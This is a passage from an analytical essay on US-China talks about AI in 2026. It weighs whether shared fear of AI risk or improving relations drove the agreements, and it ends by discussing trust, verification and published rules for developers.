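There is also direct evidence that Beijing sees the AI talks as part of the thaw. In September a foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue "integral" to the new relationship of strategic stability, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Diplomats say such things about many subjects, but the way the talks are organised supports his statement. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai noted that the trade negotiators were now the main coordinators of AI issues, partly because they already met often. The scholars therefore expected the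 AI dialogue to lean towards trade questions such as export controls. Thorbecke, by contrast, recommended keeping AI apart from tariffs and chips. If the trade talks collapsed, the officials who run the AI dialogue might have no reason to meet.

The results of the talks support the rule more strongly than their timing supports the exception. After four summits, the two governments have a statement on nuclear weapons, a dialogue, a plan for a channel and some spoken assurances. These are at the easy end of the range from incident channels to a halt, and none of them limits what either side may build. Gray's followers would have expected results like these from two rivals during a mild thaw.

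According to a second report from Asia Times (2026), some Chinese commentators think Washington asked for talks because it feared losing its lead, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. The same report said that protection of intellectual property would probably be near the top of the September agenda. On this reading, the talks are part of the competition over AI, rather than a response to a common danger or a result of friendship. That would fit the chip curbs of 16 November, but it doesn't explain why Beijing, which supposedly had the advantage, was so willing to take part.

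The two main explanations are hard to separate because the danger and the thaw increased together in 2026.

| Period | News about the danger | Relations | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Mostly forecasts and laboratory tests | Poor but steadier than in 2023 | Written statement on nuclear weapons |
| 2025 | Rapid progress in AI | Tariff war, then a truce in October | No formal talks |
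| May 2026 | Concern about AI cyberattacks | State visit and trade deals | Agreement to hold talks |
| September 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in and warnings from AI companies | State visit and tariff cuts | First exchange, a dialogue and a planned incident channel |
| November 2026 | The same concerns | Friendly summit, new chip curbs | Spoken understandings |

The events of September show most clearly how hard it is to separate the effect of fear of AI from that of better relations. In the weeks before the summit, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said they were slowing their AI development, and a senior safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at 10 percent, as ABC News reported. The day before Trump and Xi met, the two company heads asked the UN Security Council for shared rules. Either fear of AI or a thaw in relations would have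 led a government to agree to an incident channel that week.

Summits held while relations are good can reveal little about the exception, and one held in bad times would reveal more than any number held in good times. Suppose that supporters and opponents of the exception had both put the chance of some new step on AI at 80 percent for each of the three summits of 2026. All three produced a step of some kind, but a reader who began at even odds between the two views would still be at even odds. Now suppose that relations collapsed and another serious AI accident followed. Supporters might put the chance of a new agreement at 70 percent, and opponents at 20 percent. An agreement would then raise the reader's confidence in the exception from 50 to 78 percent, and a failure to agree would lower it to 27 percent.

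The closest case is 2025, when AI advanced, relations collapsed for several months and no talks took place. This is some evidence for the rule, but it would be stronger if the American presidency had not changed hands at the same time.

The two causes may also affect each other. If Sears was right that rivalry affects what leaders fear, a thaw makes them readier to see misaligned AI as a common problem, so the same accident would have more effect when relations are good than when they are bad. The talks may also improve relations. Analysts told CBS News that the September summit produced no major breakthrough but set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. If the groups do so, agreements on AI would help create the better relations that are supposed to come first.

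A more informative test may come soon. The claim that shared AI risk lets hostile states reach agreements without first improving relations will look considerably stronger if the tariff truce lapses in January and the AI dialogue continues. It will look considerably weaker if Washington approves a large arms sale to Taiwan and Beijing suspends the dialogue, as it suspended the nuclear talks in 2024.

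### Trust or visibility

Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar, considers distrust the main obstacle to the talks. A May commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". The analysts who spoke to ABC News thought substantial cooperation unlikely in the near future, but said that modest steps might lead to deeper diplomatic ties.

Others think that a government can manage without trust if it can see what its rival is doing. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), former American officials argue that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Their case does not depend on Chinese goodwill, so it could persuade an administration that regards China as an enemy. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious plan to the Security Council. Governments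 would start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and afterwards set up a global alert system.

One problem with the former officials' argument is that insight into Chinese vulnerabilities alarms Beijing for the same reason it attracts Washington. Coe and Vaynman found this problem in arms inspections, and it applies to talks too, because a delegation that expects the other side to be collecting intelligence will say little. So although visibility can replace some trust, a government has to feel fairly secure before it lets a rival observe it.

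Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar writing in Caixin, suggests that the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which might avoid some of this difficulty. Each country could write these duties into its own law and publish them, so the other could compare the rules without sending inspectors or learning anything secret. Published rules would not show whether companies obeyed them, and they would probably not cover military projects. But they would require more of developers than a channel for reporting accidents after they happen.
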